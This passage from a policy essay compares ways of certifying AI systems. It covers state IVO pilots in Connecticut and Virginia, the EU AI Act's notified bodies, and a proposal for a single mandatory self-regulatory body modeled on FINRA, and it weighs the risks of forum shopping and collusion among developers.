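Connecticut's pilot limits the market to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department approves them, and their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. As in California, this legal benefit would reward rigorous IVOs only if courts examined how each one did its work.

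A limit of five IVOs makes supervision easier, but one lenient IVO could still attract most of the companies. The department could use the pilot to find out whether this happens. It would need to record which IVOs each company approached, which one it chose and why. It would then need to give all five IVOs the same faulty system to test. Without these steps, the pilot could produce no evidence about safety, even if the companies were satisfied.

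Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* required a report by November 1, 2026 on whether an IVO system would be feasible. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards and testing methods, other states' practices and the cost to the state. If it favored IVOs, it also had to consider licensing and which state agency could run it.

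The question about measurement is a good one, but the list has none about who would choose the IVOs or how they would be paid. A legislature that relied on the study alone could adopt client choice without discussing it.

### Europe gives some developers a choice of certifier

The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, which already certify medical devices, to assess some AI systems. Developers of most "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, and AI in products that already need outside certification. A developer that needs a notified body can normally choose any one qualified to assess its type of system.

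Some developers of biometric systems can avoid notified bodies by following official European standards and checking their own work. A strict notified body then competes with self-assessment, which is faster and cheaper, as well as with more lenient notified bodies. Thomas notes that the private organizations that write the Act's technical standards consist mostly of industry participants. Those standards therefore need close public scrutiny, because they help determine which developers can skip an outside check.

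As with medical devices, the Act restricts a developer from trying another notified body after one refuses it, but lets the developer talk to several before it applies. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused or withdrawn.

The European Commission, rather than notified bodies, directly supervises the developers of the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Developers of the models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe therefore cannot choose their regulator. Europe is less consistent about biometric systems, whose developers can choose their certifier even though the people a faulty system wrongly identifies are usually strangers to the developer and have no say in that choice.

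Many of these rules do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay gives notified bodies time to hire specialists. National governments could also use the time to test these bodies on faulty AI systems before the bodies have clients. Governments did not do this for the bodies that certified medical devices.

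### One body that every developer must join

Thomas would prevent forum shopping by having Congress require AI companies above a certain size to join a single self-regulatory organization, modeled on FINRA, which every American brokerage firm must join. Thomas suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that includes every major developer except xAI. The organization would write binding rules and could fine members or suspend their models. Congress would also create an agency to supervise the organization, with the final say over rules and penalties.

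Compulsory membership has advantages. A developer that supplied a fifth of the body's budget couldn't take its money to a rival regulator, and a careful developer wouldn't lose sales to a competitor with a more lenient regulator. The body could also act quickly. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas wants a similar process for updating AI tests.

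Thomas also argues that regulatory markets waste effort, because government must duplicate private regulators' work by developing and running its own tests to check their results. This is partly true, but the experiment in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of auditors' readings. A single body would also need checking, unless the public simply trusted it.

The main danger is that developers would agree on lenient rules. In Thomas's plan, each member company has a seat on the board. Suppose a weak rule saves each of five developers $20 million and adds $500 million of expected harm to outsiders. If lawsuits and lost customers shift a tenth of that harm onto the developers, each loses $10 million and is still $10 million better off. All five would vote for the rule even if no regulators were competing.

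Thomas relies on independent directors and the supervising agency to prevent this. With a dozen member companies on the board, independent directors would need at least 13 seats to have a majority. They would also need their own technical staff, or they would depend on the companies to explain the tests they were voting on.

In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' self-regulatory organization had not stopped them. Thomas cites the scandal as a lesson already learned, since it led the SEC to require more public representation on governing boards. But that reform came after the harm, and an AI regulatory body might not get the chance to reform after a catastrophe.

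A single body would also leave government with nothing to compare it to. If two IVOs test the same model and only one finds a fault, the authority learns something about both. If one body tests every model and finds nothing, the authority can't tell whether the models are safe or the tests are poor. The authority also couldn't realistically close the only body, though it could overrule a decision or take a developer to court itself. Developers and engineers outside the body would have less reason to invent better tests, and encouraging that invention was Hadfield's main argument for having several private regulators.

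Thomas allows for outside auditors to do the testing while the single body tells them how. Detailed instructions would leave auditors less room for leniency, but if every auditor ran the same tests, they would all miss the same faults. The body could prescribe three-quarters of each assessment and leave the rest to the auditor's own methods. The supervising agency could assign the auditors and compare their findings. The body should also be able to tighten a test immediately but need the agency's approval to relax one, so that its members could not pass off a weaker standard as a minor update.
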